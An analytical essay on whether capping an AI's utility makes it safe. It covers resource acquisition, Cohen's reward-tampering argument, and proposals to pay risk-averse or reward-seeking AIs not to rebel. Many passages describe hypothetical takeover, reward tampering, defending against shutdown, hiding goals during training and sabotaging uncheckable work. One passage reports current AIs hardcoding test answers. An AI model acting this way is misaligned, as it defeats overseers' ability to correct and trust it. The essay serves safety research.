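Real machines have finite memories and limited working lives, so none will ever face infinitely many options. Liu and Koenig note that a planning problem with finitely many states, actions and steps always has a finite maximal expected utility. Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on infinite sets of options a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort, but a designer of real machines has less reason to object to one.

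However, a finite limit can produce a best option that nobody would want. Suppose a machine playing the waiting game will run for exactly 2⁶⁴ steps. Its best policy is to act at the last step, so doubling its lifetime would double the wait. At one step per second, it would wait about 585 billion years, though it could have had a reward of 0.999 in less than 17 minutes.

The best option may also be impossible to find. If the machine can use any stopping rule that fits in its memory, it has finitely many rules to choose from, and among those that eventually stop, one stops last. But finding that rule is a version of the Busy Beaver problem, which no program can solve for every size of memory.

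In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that robots working in the real world have no usable finite list of options. He describes an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is better than delivering it to the second. But delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering it to the first, and delivering it to the first and then recharging is better still. The robot can nearly always improve a plan by adding another useful task, so we should expect no plan to be the best.

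Plans that cover the rest of the robot's existence would avoid this problem, because nothing could be added to them. But a robot that takes account of only 300 yes-or-no facts about its surroundings can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, and such a plan would need an instruction for each. Pollock's figures suggest that even if finiteness ensures that a best plan exists, the robot often can't find it. The summary of *Thinking about Acting* (2006) in Pollock's *Publications* recommends that an agent find a good overall plan and improve it as better ones come along.

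Having finitely many options also guarantees a best one only if preferences don't run in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives Warren Quinn's example of a man attached to a machine with 1,001 settings. Each step up increases the electric current by too little for him to notice and earns him $10,000, so he always prefers the next setting. But he also prefers the lowest setting to the highest, which is agonising, so no setting is best. An agent that maximises a utility function can't have circular preferences, because numbers can't be ranked in a circle.

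### What a designer could build

A program has to produce an action, so a designer can't rely on a ranking alone. The most practical approach is to have the program search for a whole policy within a tolerance ε of the supremum, then follow it without reconsidering. The value of ε is arbitrary, but the designer can choose it based on how much a further improvement would be worth to the people who use the machine.

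The designer also needs a good estimate of the supremum, which may be well below the ceiling. If utilities have a ceiling of 1 but the machine can only approach 0.6, a program searching for a policy worth at least 0.99 will never find one. For an agent as general as AIXI, even ε-optimal policies are hard to compute. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work showing that a program can generate a series of guesses that eventually settles on such a policy, but in general there is no way to tell when it has settled.

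The commitment matters because an agent that still wants as much reward as possible will find, at step 100, that step 101 gives more. If delay has a real drawback, the designer can avoid the need for a commitment by including a penalty for it in the reward. Suppose each wait reduces the reward by 0.0001. Waiting at step 99 gains slightly more than that and waiting at step 100 gains slightly less, so step 100 is the best time to act, and the agent will have no reason to wait longer when it gets there.

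## The case that a ceiling does not end the pursuit of resources

A small penalty for delay is enough to stop an agent from waiting for ever, and a small penalty for gathering resources can stop it from gathering them for ever. Writers who doubt that a ceiling on utility would make a powerful machine safe worry mainly that the machine might not face the second penalty.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a danger called infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the book's chapter on it, even an agent whose goal is only ten paperclips could do this. Bostrom's argument assumes only that the machine takes whichever option has the highest expected utility, however small the difference, so it would choose 0.999999 over 0.999998. However close the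 machine is to its ceiling, it will take more resources if they raise its expected utility at all. The summary also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require the machine to enjoy power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe three ways extra resources could still help a nearly satisfied machine. It might never be certain that it has succeeded, it might have to defend its success for ever, or it might have many satisfied preferences but one that is not.

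### Doubt that never reaches zero

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) gives an example similar to the traveller's locked front door, in which a machine has the task of filling a cauldron. Even if the machine is already 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it would use any spare resources to raise that probability. Bostrom points out in his book that a machine can always give some probability to having hallucinated its paperclips or having false memories of making them.

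As Bostrom notes, information that will never affect a decision has no value to an agent that wants it only for its usefulness. Suppose an agent wants exactly ten paperclips and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted. It has a test that detects every miscount but also gives a false alarm once in a thousand uses. After one alarm, the chance of a miscount is still only about 0.1%, so the agent should leave the paperclips alone, which makes a single test worthless. But three independent alarms in a row would make a miscount about 99.9% likely, so three tests are worth having. The smaller the agent's initial doubt, the more testing equipment it needs before any result could justify acting.

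A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose an agent that spends R units of resources on tests and repairs has a probability of success of

1 − e^(−kR)

where k measures how quickly resources remove doubt. If k is 0.1, then 10 units give a 63% chance of success, 50 units give 99.3% and 100 units give 99.995%. One more unit adds about k·e^(−kR), which shrinks quickly but is always above zero.

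Now suppose acquiring each unit also reduces the agent's utility by a small amount, c. The agent should stop when the gain from one more unit falls to c, which happens when R = (1/k) × ln(k/c).

| Cost per unit | Agent stops near | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 115 units | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 184 units | 1 in 100 million |
| 0 | Never | Keeps shrinking |

Making resources a thousand times cheaper adds only 69 units to what the agent uses. This reassuring result depends on doubt about success falling exponentially as resources grow. If the probability of success with R units is R/(R+1) instead, doubt falls much more slowly, and the agent stops near 1,000 units at the higher cost and near 31,600 at the lower one.

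Whatever the formula, an agent whose utility runs from 0 to 1 can't gain more than 1 in total, so it will never buy more than 1/c units at a cost of c each. If c is 10⁻⁶, that is a million units. An agent with no ceiling has no such limit and keeps buying for as long as each unit is worth more than it costs. A ceiling therefore restrains the agent only when resources have a cost.

### What could make resources costly

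In his footnote about the 32 paperclips, Bostrom writes that the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". People stop rechecking a locked door because they get tired or bored, or have other things to do. A machine might have none of these reasons to stop.

Having several uses for resources doesn't necessarily give an agent a reason to gather fewer of them. An agent that must divide its energy between counting its paperclips and guarding them has two reasons to collect more energy. The drawbacks of gathering resources restrain the agent only if they reduce something it cares about.

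A designer could add such a penalty by subtracting a small amount of utility for each unit of energy used. The penalty would have to cover energy used by any helpers the agent builds, or the agent could avoid it by delegating the work. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such restraint would last, and argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that planning tends towards pushing as hard as possible.

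Diminishing returns alone don't end the pursuit of resources. A reader's comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, recommends training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility so that they don't use up the world's resources checking their work. But the agent in the table has steeply diminishing returns, and it still never stops seeking more resources when using them has no downside.

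Risk can also deter a machine from seeking more resources. If another round of checks would raise the chance of success by one in a billion, but building the equipment has a one-in-a-million chance of provoking people to shut the machine down before it finishes, the machine does better without the checks. Such a risk restrains only a machine that people can still stop, and how large the risk must be to deter it depends on how much it already has.

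A deadline also limits checking. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons would make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. If an agent's only goal is to have ten paperclips on the table at noon, nothing it does after noon can affect whether it succeeded, so further tests are worthless. Before noon, it could still use as many resources as it could get, but it would have little time to get them.

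### Success that needs defending

Many goals have no deadline. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. It could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, then build defences so nobody could ever paint it blue. An AI that wanted to protect something until the end of time might gather matter from across the universe in case distant aliens arrived millions of years later.

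Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, the highest possible, but at each step has a probability h of losing the reward signal for good. After that it gets 0. Its expected return, V, is the reward it gets now plus the discounted value of being in the same position at the next step:

V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

If γ is 0.99 and there is no risk of loss, the return is 100. Small risks reduce it as follows.

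| Chance of loss per step | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.02 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.90 |

Like Ring and Orseau's agent with the delusion box, this one can gain only by making its reward last. Cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds about 8 to the return, so the agent would give up one step's reward to build the defences that achieve this. Cutting it again to 1 in 100,000 adds only 0.88, which is less than one step's reward.

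A more patient agent would keep building. With γ at 0.9999, cutting the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises the expected return from about 5,000 to about 9,091, so the agent would give up thousands of steps' rewards to achieve it. As in the waiting game, discounting at 0.99 acts like a 1% risk at each step, so risks far below 1% make little difference to an agent with that discount, but they can matter a great deal to one that discounts less.

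An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, without discounting, may need defences that keep improving. If it faces a constant risk of permanently losing its reward signal at each step, however small, it is certain to lose the signal eventually, and its long-run average reward will be 0. If the risk instead starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves at every step, the agent has a better than 99.9% chance of keeping its reward for ever. However, it may not need more resources at every step to improve its defences.

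Discounting doesn't necessarily stop an agent from expanding either. Bostrom considers an agent that might launch another space probe 100 million years from now. Because of discounting, the agent today places almost no value on the resources the probe would bring back, but it also places almost no value on the resources needed to launch it. If the launch will be worthwhile when the time comes, discounting gives the agent no reason to cancel it.

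The delay between making a sacrifice and benefiting from it matters. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward a million steps away has a weight of less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. Such an agent would give up almost nothing today for a wall that would be useful only when aliens arrived a million steps later. The alien example therefore needs an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

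### One preference left over

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some human preferences are easy to satisfy. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but a person with enough oxygen doesn't keep collecting canisters. Other preferences, such as the wish to make the world better, are much harder to exhaust, so a person who has both kinds can always use more resources. Similarly, they argue, an AI might satisfy nearly all its strange goals with the output of one nuclear power station and still want the rest of the universe for the remaining goal.

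This doesn't require the remaining preference to be strong. Suppose most of an agent's utility comes from goals it has fully achieved, and the rest is w × R/(R+1), where R is the amount of resources it uses for one further goal. If acquiring resources doesn't lower its utility, the agent wants more of them whether w is a thousandth or a billionth. If acquiring each unit lowers its utility by a billionth, the strength of the preference matters. The agent stops near 1,000 units if w is a thousandth, stops near 31 if w is a millionth, and acquires none if w is a billionth.

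Yudkowsky and Soares add that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can't be fully satisfied. If an agent has 50 independent preferences and each has a 95% chance of being easy to satisfy, the chance that all 50 are easy to satisfy is about 8%. But a larger set of preferences is also more likely to include one that gathering resources would frustrate, such as a wish to leave living things undisturbed.

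They reply with the example of chimpanzees, which are endangered because people want land and wood, even though many people care about them and try to protect them. Having plenty of land elsewhere doesn't protect the chimpanzees' habitat, because people can use both. Similarly, an AI with access to the rest of the solar system could use the Earth too. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI would give up very little by leaving it alone, but it would still need a reason to do so.

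Even a weak preference for leaving people alone could be reason enough to do so if it outweighed the value of that half a billionth. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this comforting, because an AI that wanted to keep humans around might not want to keep them in conditions they would choose. Their argument about how much an AI with one insatiable preference might want is convincing, but what happens to people also depends on the AI's other preferences.

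### An agent that controls its own reward

The computer scientists Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne applied this kind of reasoning to reinforcement learning in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The designers hope the AI will learn to improve the world.

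The AI's experience fits two theories equally well: its reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. To find out, the AI could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the AI would learn that it can get a reward of 1 without improving anything. Its best plan would then be to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

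The argument makes six assumptions, and Cohen describes cases in which some of them would fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | A narrow task that a fixed set of habits can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent designed to plan differently |
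| It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the theory its designers intended | A chess program that has no reason to model the outside world |
| Experiments are cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would let it take control of its reward for good | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | An agent not much more capable than people |

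The AI could also tamper with its reward at a point after the camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that replaces the program calculating its reward with one that always gives the maximum. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that rewriting a line of code would be much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that this wouldn't be enough, because people might notice and shut the machine down the next day. The agent would have the maximum reward but wouldn't be sure of keeping it.

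The argument therefore still applies when reward has a ceiling. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen as saying that such an agent can always use more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors. The agent might build defences against a comet even if a collision were extremely unlikely. Eventually it would compete with people for the energy they need to grow food.

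When the podcast's host objected that comet defences would be costly, Cohen answered that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but it is unclear how to build this into an agent. If an action raised the probability of keeping the maximum reward for a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, the agent would take it. This is true of an agent that cares only about reward and can act without risk. But taking over the world is probably risky, and Cohen thinks an agent that couldn't win would avoid doing anything that looked bad, because people would turn it off.

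Relying on other advanced AIs to stop a very capable agent may not work either. Cohen suggests that the agent could offer each of them the maximum reward for ever in return for not interfering. Because their rewards have ceilings, the agent could satisfy all of them without giving up much of its own security. People might be able to make AIs a similar offer, which is part of the argument in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*.

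### Does the agent have to test its reward?

The third assumption is probably the weakest, because it concerns what a machine finds plausible before it has any evidence to distinguish the theories. Suppose the AI receives a reward of 0.9 per step from the box and has a discount factor of 0.99. It can give up one step's reward to test the camera. If the camera theory is right, it can then get 1 per step, which adds 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 to its return. The test is worthwhile only if the AI gives the camera theory a probability above 0.9/9.9, or about 9%.

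An agent that weights theories by length, as AIXI does, might not give the camera theory enough probability to make the test worthwhile. If describing the camera takes ten extra bits, the camera theory gets only about 1/1,000 of the probability of the box theory, and the agent doesn't run the test. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the threshold for running the test falls to about 0.09%, which the camera theory just exceeds, so the same agent runs it.

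The incentive is also weaker when the AI's reward is already near the ceiling. If the AI gets 0.99 per step and its discount factor is 0.99, success would add only 0.99 to its return, no more than it loses by running the test. It wouldn't run the test unless the loss were smaller. If a test sacrificed only a thousandth of a step's reward, it would be worthwhile at a probability of success above 0.1%, and Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find tests that sacrifice little reward. Learning what controls its reward could also help the AI protect that reward, which this calculation leaves out.

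For a chess program, the intended theory, "I get reward for winning", takes much less description than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game. Cohen thinks a chess program would therefore ignore the second theory. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can describe the camera theory with little extra effort.

Designers might try to rule out the camera theory by showing the AI examples in which they cover the box with a false number, then press a button that tells the AI to ignore the reward. Cohen points out that this evidence also fits a revised theory, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Repeated examples might make such theories complicated enough for the AI to dismiss, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether this could work.

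A more basic objection is that the AI may not be trying to get reward at all. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is a signal that shapes a system during training, and that the system need not want it. Similarly, breeding the dogs that perform best in a contest doesn't necessarily produce dogs that care about the scoring rules.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with what it observes. In a separate forum comment, Cohen argues that sufficiently advanced agents would fail at some tasks if they didn't test rival theories of what leads to reinforcement.

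The reply is most convincing for an agent that keeps receiving rewards and learning from them while it works, and less convincing for a system that gets no reward after training and only applies what it has learned. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings, but a system doesn't always need a reward signal to be useful. A chatbot, for example, can learn what a user wants by reading their instructions. It might come to value hearing "perfect, that's great", as Cohen suggests, or it might treat those words only as evidence that it has helped. Both would often lead to the same behaviour during training, so we can't tell from the six assumptions which one the chatbot would learn.

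### A flat top and what happens there

If an agent reaches its maximum with certainty and has nothing left to protect, extra resources are worth nothing to it. It then has no reason to take over the world, but also no reason not to.

When several plans have the same expected utility, a maximiser may choose any of them. Suppose 1,000 plans would each give an agent a utility of 1, but only ten of them leave people unharmed. If it chooses at random, there is a 1% chance that people will be safe. The agent may harm people without being hostile to them, because its utility function assigns the same value to all 1,000 plans.

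The damage could also happen before the agent is satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that can be fully satisfied may still need a solar system or a galaxy. It would start on Earth, and the easiest way to reach its goal might be to use up Earth's resources and leave the planet uninhabitable. It could reach its goal without killing anyone, but if it doesn't care about people, it "won't necessarily bother". It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence.

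Indifference does have some advantages. An agent that has finished its task and can't lose what it has achieved gains nothing by resisting being switched off. A very small penalty on effort can also decide what an indifferent agent does. If doing nothing takes slightly less effort than anything else, the agent will do nothing. But if building a road through a village takes slightly less effort than building around it, the same penalty gives the agent a reason to go through.

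A designer could add a second rule to choose between tied plans, such as preferring the plan that changes the agent's surroundings least. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes putting a similar condition in the goal itself, so that the agent must make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise stopping the world from going on as usual. The commenter argues that anyone who can specify "ten paperclips" should be able to specify the rest. An agent that understood the whole goal correctly wouldn't cover the Earth with testing equipment to remove a last doubt about its paperclips, because that would count as failure. But "going on as usual" is much harder to define than ten paperclips, and a mistake in the definition could leave out something people need.

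A tie-breaking rule has a different weakness, because it applies only when plans have exactly equal expected utility. If taking over a power station raises the probability of success from 0.999999998 to 0.999999999, the two plans aren't tied and the rule doesn't apply. The designer could make the agent round expected utilities to six decimal places, so that both plans count as 1. The agent would then leave the power station alone if doing so changed its surroundings less.

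## The case that a ceiling makes an agent cheap to satisfy

An agent near its utility ceiling can gain very little more utility, but it could lose nearly all it has. It would therefore take over a power station to gain a billionth of a unit only if the attempt carried almost no risk. Some researchers want to use this to make powerful AI systems safer.

### The odds a satisfied agent needs

Suppose an agent's expected utility is 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it seizes power, its utility will rise to 0.9999. If it tries and fails, people will shut it down and its utility will be 0. With a probability q of failure, the attempt is worth (1 − q) × 0.9999, so the agent should make it only if

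(1 − q) × 0.9999 > 0.999

This requires q to be less than 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.0009, so the agent leaves people in charge unless it is more than 99.9% sure of winning. An agent with no ceiling, as in Aumann's argument, would accept a much lower chance of winning if the prize were big enough.

The threshold also depends on how much the agent would lose by failing. If failure would lower its utility only from 0.999 to 0.99, it should try whenever the chance of failure is below about 9%. If it would lose nothing by failing, it should always try. A ceiling therefore deters an agent only if people can take away something it already has, so researchers who want to rely on ceilings also want to give AIs something to lose.

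In the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, based mostly on Carl Shulman's work, Salamon imagined an AI in a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. It could instead cooperate and receive a reward. If shutdown is worth 0 and the universe is worth 1, the AI will prefer any certain reward worth more than 0.8.

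The size of the reward needed depends on where the ceiling is. In another of Salamon's examples, an AI wants up to n copies of a particular genome. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make n copies, the AI prefers getting that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of getting everything. Both sides then gain from a deal, because people keep almost the whole universe and the AI avoids a gamble.

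Salamon argued that even an AI with an enormous limit might be fairly risk-averse. If that limit, n, is far more than the known universe could hold, the AI may care mostly about a tiny chance that undiscovered physics would let it reach much more. It would then want resources for physics experiments, and ten times the resources wouldn't make a discovery ten times as likely. This suggests that its utility would rise more slowly than its resources, but not that a small amount of resources would satisfy it.

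### The price of preventing a rebellion

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill worked out what such deals might cost in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which Forethought published in June 2026. They propose training AIs so that each extra unit of money or computing power adds less utility than the last. Developers would still try to give their AIs the right goals. But if an AI turned out to want something else, such as paperclips, they could pay it not to rebel.

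Thornley and MacAskill recommend CARA, under which the utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α controls how quickly the utility of each extra dollar falls. If α is 0.01, wealth of $100 gives a utility of 0.63, $394 gives 0.98 and $1,000 gives 0.99995.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a probability p of succeeding and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Success would make it so rich that its utility would be practically 1, so rebelling is worth p. The developers offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks they will pay with probability t. Cooperating is worth t(1 − e^(−αx)), which is more than p if

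x > (1/α) × ln(t/(t − p))

In the paper's main example, α is 0.01, the rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI is only 51% sure of getting paid. The break-even payment is 100 × ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a permanent wage of about 10¢ a day. A risk-neutral AI, whose utility is proportional to its wealth, would need an offer of more than half the universe even if it were certain of getting paid, and about 98% if it were only 51% sure.

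The formula gives these payments for an AI with α = 0.01:

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Trust that developers will pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 90% | 95% | $294 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 50% | 50.01% | $852 |
| 51% | 50% | No amount is enough |

The payment needed stays small until the AI's trust is almost as low as its chance of winning. Once trust falls as low as that chance, no payment works. Small payments also help build trust, because a company can pay 10¢ a day for years, whereas an AI would have good reason to doubt a promise of half the universe. But developers control nearly everything an AI sees, so it may wonder whether the payments are real.

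Copies of the same AI may not care about one another's money, so Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying each copy separately. Paying a million copies 10¢ a day each would cost $100,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill would pay far more than the minimum, partly in case they have misjudged the AI's preferences and partly because AIs may have interests that matter morally.

Outsiders could also make offers. If the AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay $394 and a rival is at most 50% likely to pay, the rival can't outbid them, even by offering the universe. Thornley and MacAskill expect AIs to trust their developers more, since an outsider's offer might be a test and outsiders have no record of paying. But by the same reasoning, if the AI trusted a rival more than its developers, the rival could buy its help for a few hundred dollars.

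### Choosing the curve

The ceiling is one reason for choosing CARA. Without it, some prize would always be large enough to beat the developers' offer. Another reason is that extra wealth, like the extra lives in the ancient Egypt example, never changes which gamble a CARA agent prefers, so the agent doesn't take more risks as it gets richer.

Most other kinds of risk aversion don't have this property. An agent with logarithmic utility would refuse an even chance of losing $90 or gaining $500 if it had $100, but accept if it had $10,000. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would refuse whatever its wealth. Because a CARA agent's choice doesn't depend on its wealth, it is also easier to train: trainers can tell which gamble it should choose without knowing how rich it believes it is.

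The value of α must be small enough that the AI doesn't prefer petty theft. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 0.50 and stealing about 0.09. If α is above roughly 0.07, $10 gives the AI more than half its maximum utility, so it steals the money.

A much smaller α can also work. With α = 10⁻⁶, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about everyday sums, and is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Stopping it from rebelling in the main example takes about $3.9 million, or a wage of around $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day's work by a superintelligent AI would be worth much more than that. Developers therefore have a wide range of acceptable α values to aim for, which matters because training will produce only a rough approximation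 to CARA. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can produce even that. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two of four models, training the model's general character worked better in unfamiliar situations than direct training.

### Satisfying an AI that wants a high score

Some AIs may already have preferences that are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) reports that current AIs routinely do things their developers don't want in order to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code. If an AI is a reward-seeker, meaning that it wants a high score for its own sake, developers can give it the top score using almost no resources.

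In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that developers should satisfy an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources. He compares such preferences to hunger. Hunger doesn't make people bad, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. A hungry dog obeys its trainer if that is the best way to get food, but it is less likely to obey if the trainer can't see it or if someone has spilled food nearby. Similarly, an AI that badly wants a high score may do poor work when its developers can't check the results.

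Mallen proposes an experiment to find out how much an AI needs. Developers pick a typical task and a neutral outcome, such as no payment, that the AI gets if they catch it misbehaving. They look for a cheap reward, S, that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the thing it most wants among those they can afford and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. If the neutral outcome has a utility of 0 and the best affordable one has a utility of 1, S has a utility of about 0.99. The same method placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff for the traveller.

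The developers repeat this on different tasks and give the AI what it chooses each time. Once the AI is in regular use, they give it S for every task, perhaps with a bonus for good work, unless they catch it undermining them. The method doesn't suit every preference. For example, if an AI wants its developers to store a permanent copy of it, they can't honestly offer this in one experiment and withhold it in the next.

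If the AI wants only things that take few resources to provide, it has no reason to rebel unless its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its trust in the developers. With 90% trust, this threshold is about 89%. But the scale stops at 1, the value of the best outcome that the developers could provide with few resources. If the AI also wants to run the world, and values that at 10, it will rebel at the same level of trust when its chance of success is above about 9%.

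### Whether a satisfied AI would still work

Mallen worries that a satisfied AI might stop trying. In theory, the bonus prevents this, because an agent that strictly maximises its utility will work for the last 0.01 unless that conflicts with something else it wants. In practice, an AI that already has almost everything it wants might give up after its code fails the tests ten times. More training could restore its effort, but could also leave it dissatisfied with rewards that used to be enough.

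An AI might be most likely to slack off when satisfying it matters least for safety. Mallen points out that a single-minded reward-seeker would keep working for the bonus. An AI that slacks off instead probably doesn't want reward strongly or coherently enough to take over the world for it. Satisfying an AI might also improve its work on problems with hard-to-check results, because it would no longer need to make weak research look good to get a high score.

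Mallen tried a simple version of the experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He gave it a draft of his essay and asked it to explain the importance of the Stamp Act to the American Revolution. As a reward, it could choose either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever it wanted most, costing up to $50. The model denied having hidden preferences and chose the donation. He learned little from this, because he had accidentally made the first option at least as good as the second. When he raised the limit on the second option to $60 and asked again, the model refused to choose.

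Two short conversations can't show whether the model had such preferences. According to a summary of its reasoning in the second one, the model denied being a reward-seeker. Mallen takes this as a sign that the model thought such preferences were unwelcome, which might discourage an AI from revealing them. He thinks the biggest obstacle to his proposal is finding out what an AI really wants.

### Designing a preference to be easy to satisfy

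Developers could also try to give an AI a preference that they know how to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, published in April 2026, addresses reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing the task properly. If training rewards this behaviour, it may also strengthen dangerous motives, such as a desire for power. The paper proposes teaching the AI in advance to want a good score on its current task, so that training strengthens this fairly harmless motive instead, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam.

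After training, the developers tell the AI that it will get the maximum score as long as it does nothing dangerous. The spillway motive then gives it no reason to prefer one safe action to another, so it acts on its other motives. If those include wanting to help the user, it should try to fix a faulty program properly and say so if it fails.

This only works if the AI doesn't care about a number in a particular piece of memory, so Redwood Research wants it to care about its score the way some students care about grades. If a teacher enters a mark incorrectly, such a student can still be proud of having done what the teacher asked. An AI with this attitude would have no reason to tamper with that memory, and its developers could satisfy it just by telling it how they will score its work.

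The AI therefore has to believe what its developers say about scoring, while ignoring anyone else who promises it a high score. Its desire for a score must also stay the same while it is in use. Even then, a guaranteed score would not stop habits that have become automatic, such as cheating whenever a test looks hard. Encouraging the AI to care about scores could also make it cheat more during training, or crowd out the motives that are supposed to take over afterwards. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) reports that the method can reduce reward hacking after training.

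### An AI that expects to win

No payment will deter an AI that thinks it is more likely to succeed in rebelling than to be paid. With α = 0.01 and complete trust that it will be paid, a payment worth $800 gives the AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were higher than that. If it is only 95% confident of being paid, no payment can deter it once its chance of success is above 95%.

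Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They hope to make deals with AIs that aren't yet so powerful, including earlier versions of the same system. An AI that sees an opportunity to rebel may suspect that the opportunity is a test or that someone is monitoring it. Developers could pay such an AI to look for security flaws or to help make later systems safe. Mallen also expects payments to stop working once AIs become vastly more capable than people. Both proposals would therefore give people more time, and their value depends on how well people use it.

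A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this could remove useful warnings, because a reckless AI might rebel early and fail, while a cautious one would wait until nobody could stop it. The authors replied that an AI could provide compelling evidence of its bad intentions in return for payment, without the damage of a failed rebellion. For example, developers could give it some money to spend as it liked, within safe limits, and see whether it bought paperclips.

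This might reveal a problem sooner, but a failed takeover would probably alarm governments much more than a strange purchase. Developers might also retrain the AI until it stopped making such purchases, which could teach it to hide its goals. The reply is more convincing about what researchers would learn than about how the public would react.

### Preferences that payment leaves unsatisfied

Satisfying one preference can give the others more influence, but it can also make rebellion less attractive. Suppose an AI's score accounts for 0.9 of its possible utility and power for the other 0.1, and a successful takeover would give it both and a failed one neither. If its developers give it a low score, cooperating might be worth only 0.3, so the AI will rebel if its chance of success is above 30%. If they guarantee it the maximum score, cooperating is worth 0.9 and the threshold rises to 90%.

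But when nobody can catch it, the AI now gets its full score whatever it does, so only its desire for power can affect its choices. Mallen describes such an AI as essentially 100% ambitious, except that it is still very afraid of getting caught. It might be less likely to rebel openly but more likely to sabotage research that nobody can check. Mallen would want evidence that nearly all of an AI's other unwanted preferences also take few resources to satisfy before satisfying its desire for a high score.

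For a similar reason, Thornley and MacAskill prefer paying AIs in money or computing power to giving them points. An AI that is cautious about points may still be willing to gamble everything for more paperclips. But it can use money for almost any goal. Suppose an AI wants only to maximise the expected number of paperclips, and knows that each extra dollar buys the same number. If it is rational, it will be risk-neutral about money. Training that makes it truly risk-averse about money must therefore change its goals, its beliefs or its rationality. Thornley and MacAskill think its goals are the most likely to change, because mistaken beliefs or irrational choices would hurt its performance in the rest of its training.

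The argument assumes that training changes the AI's preferences. An AI that understood what its trainers wanted could choose the safe gambles during training and wait for a chance to take a much bigger one. Thornley and MacAskill recognise this danger, but hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it becomes capable of such deception.

### Catastrophes and threats

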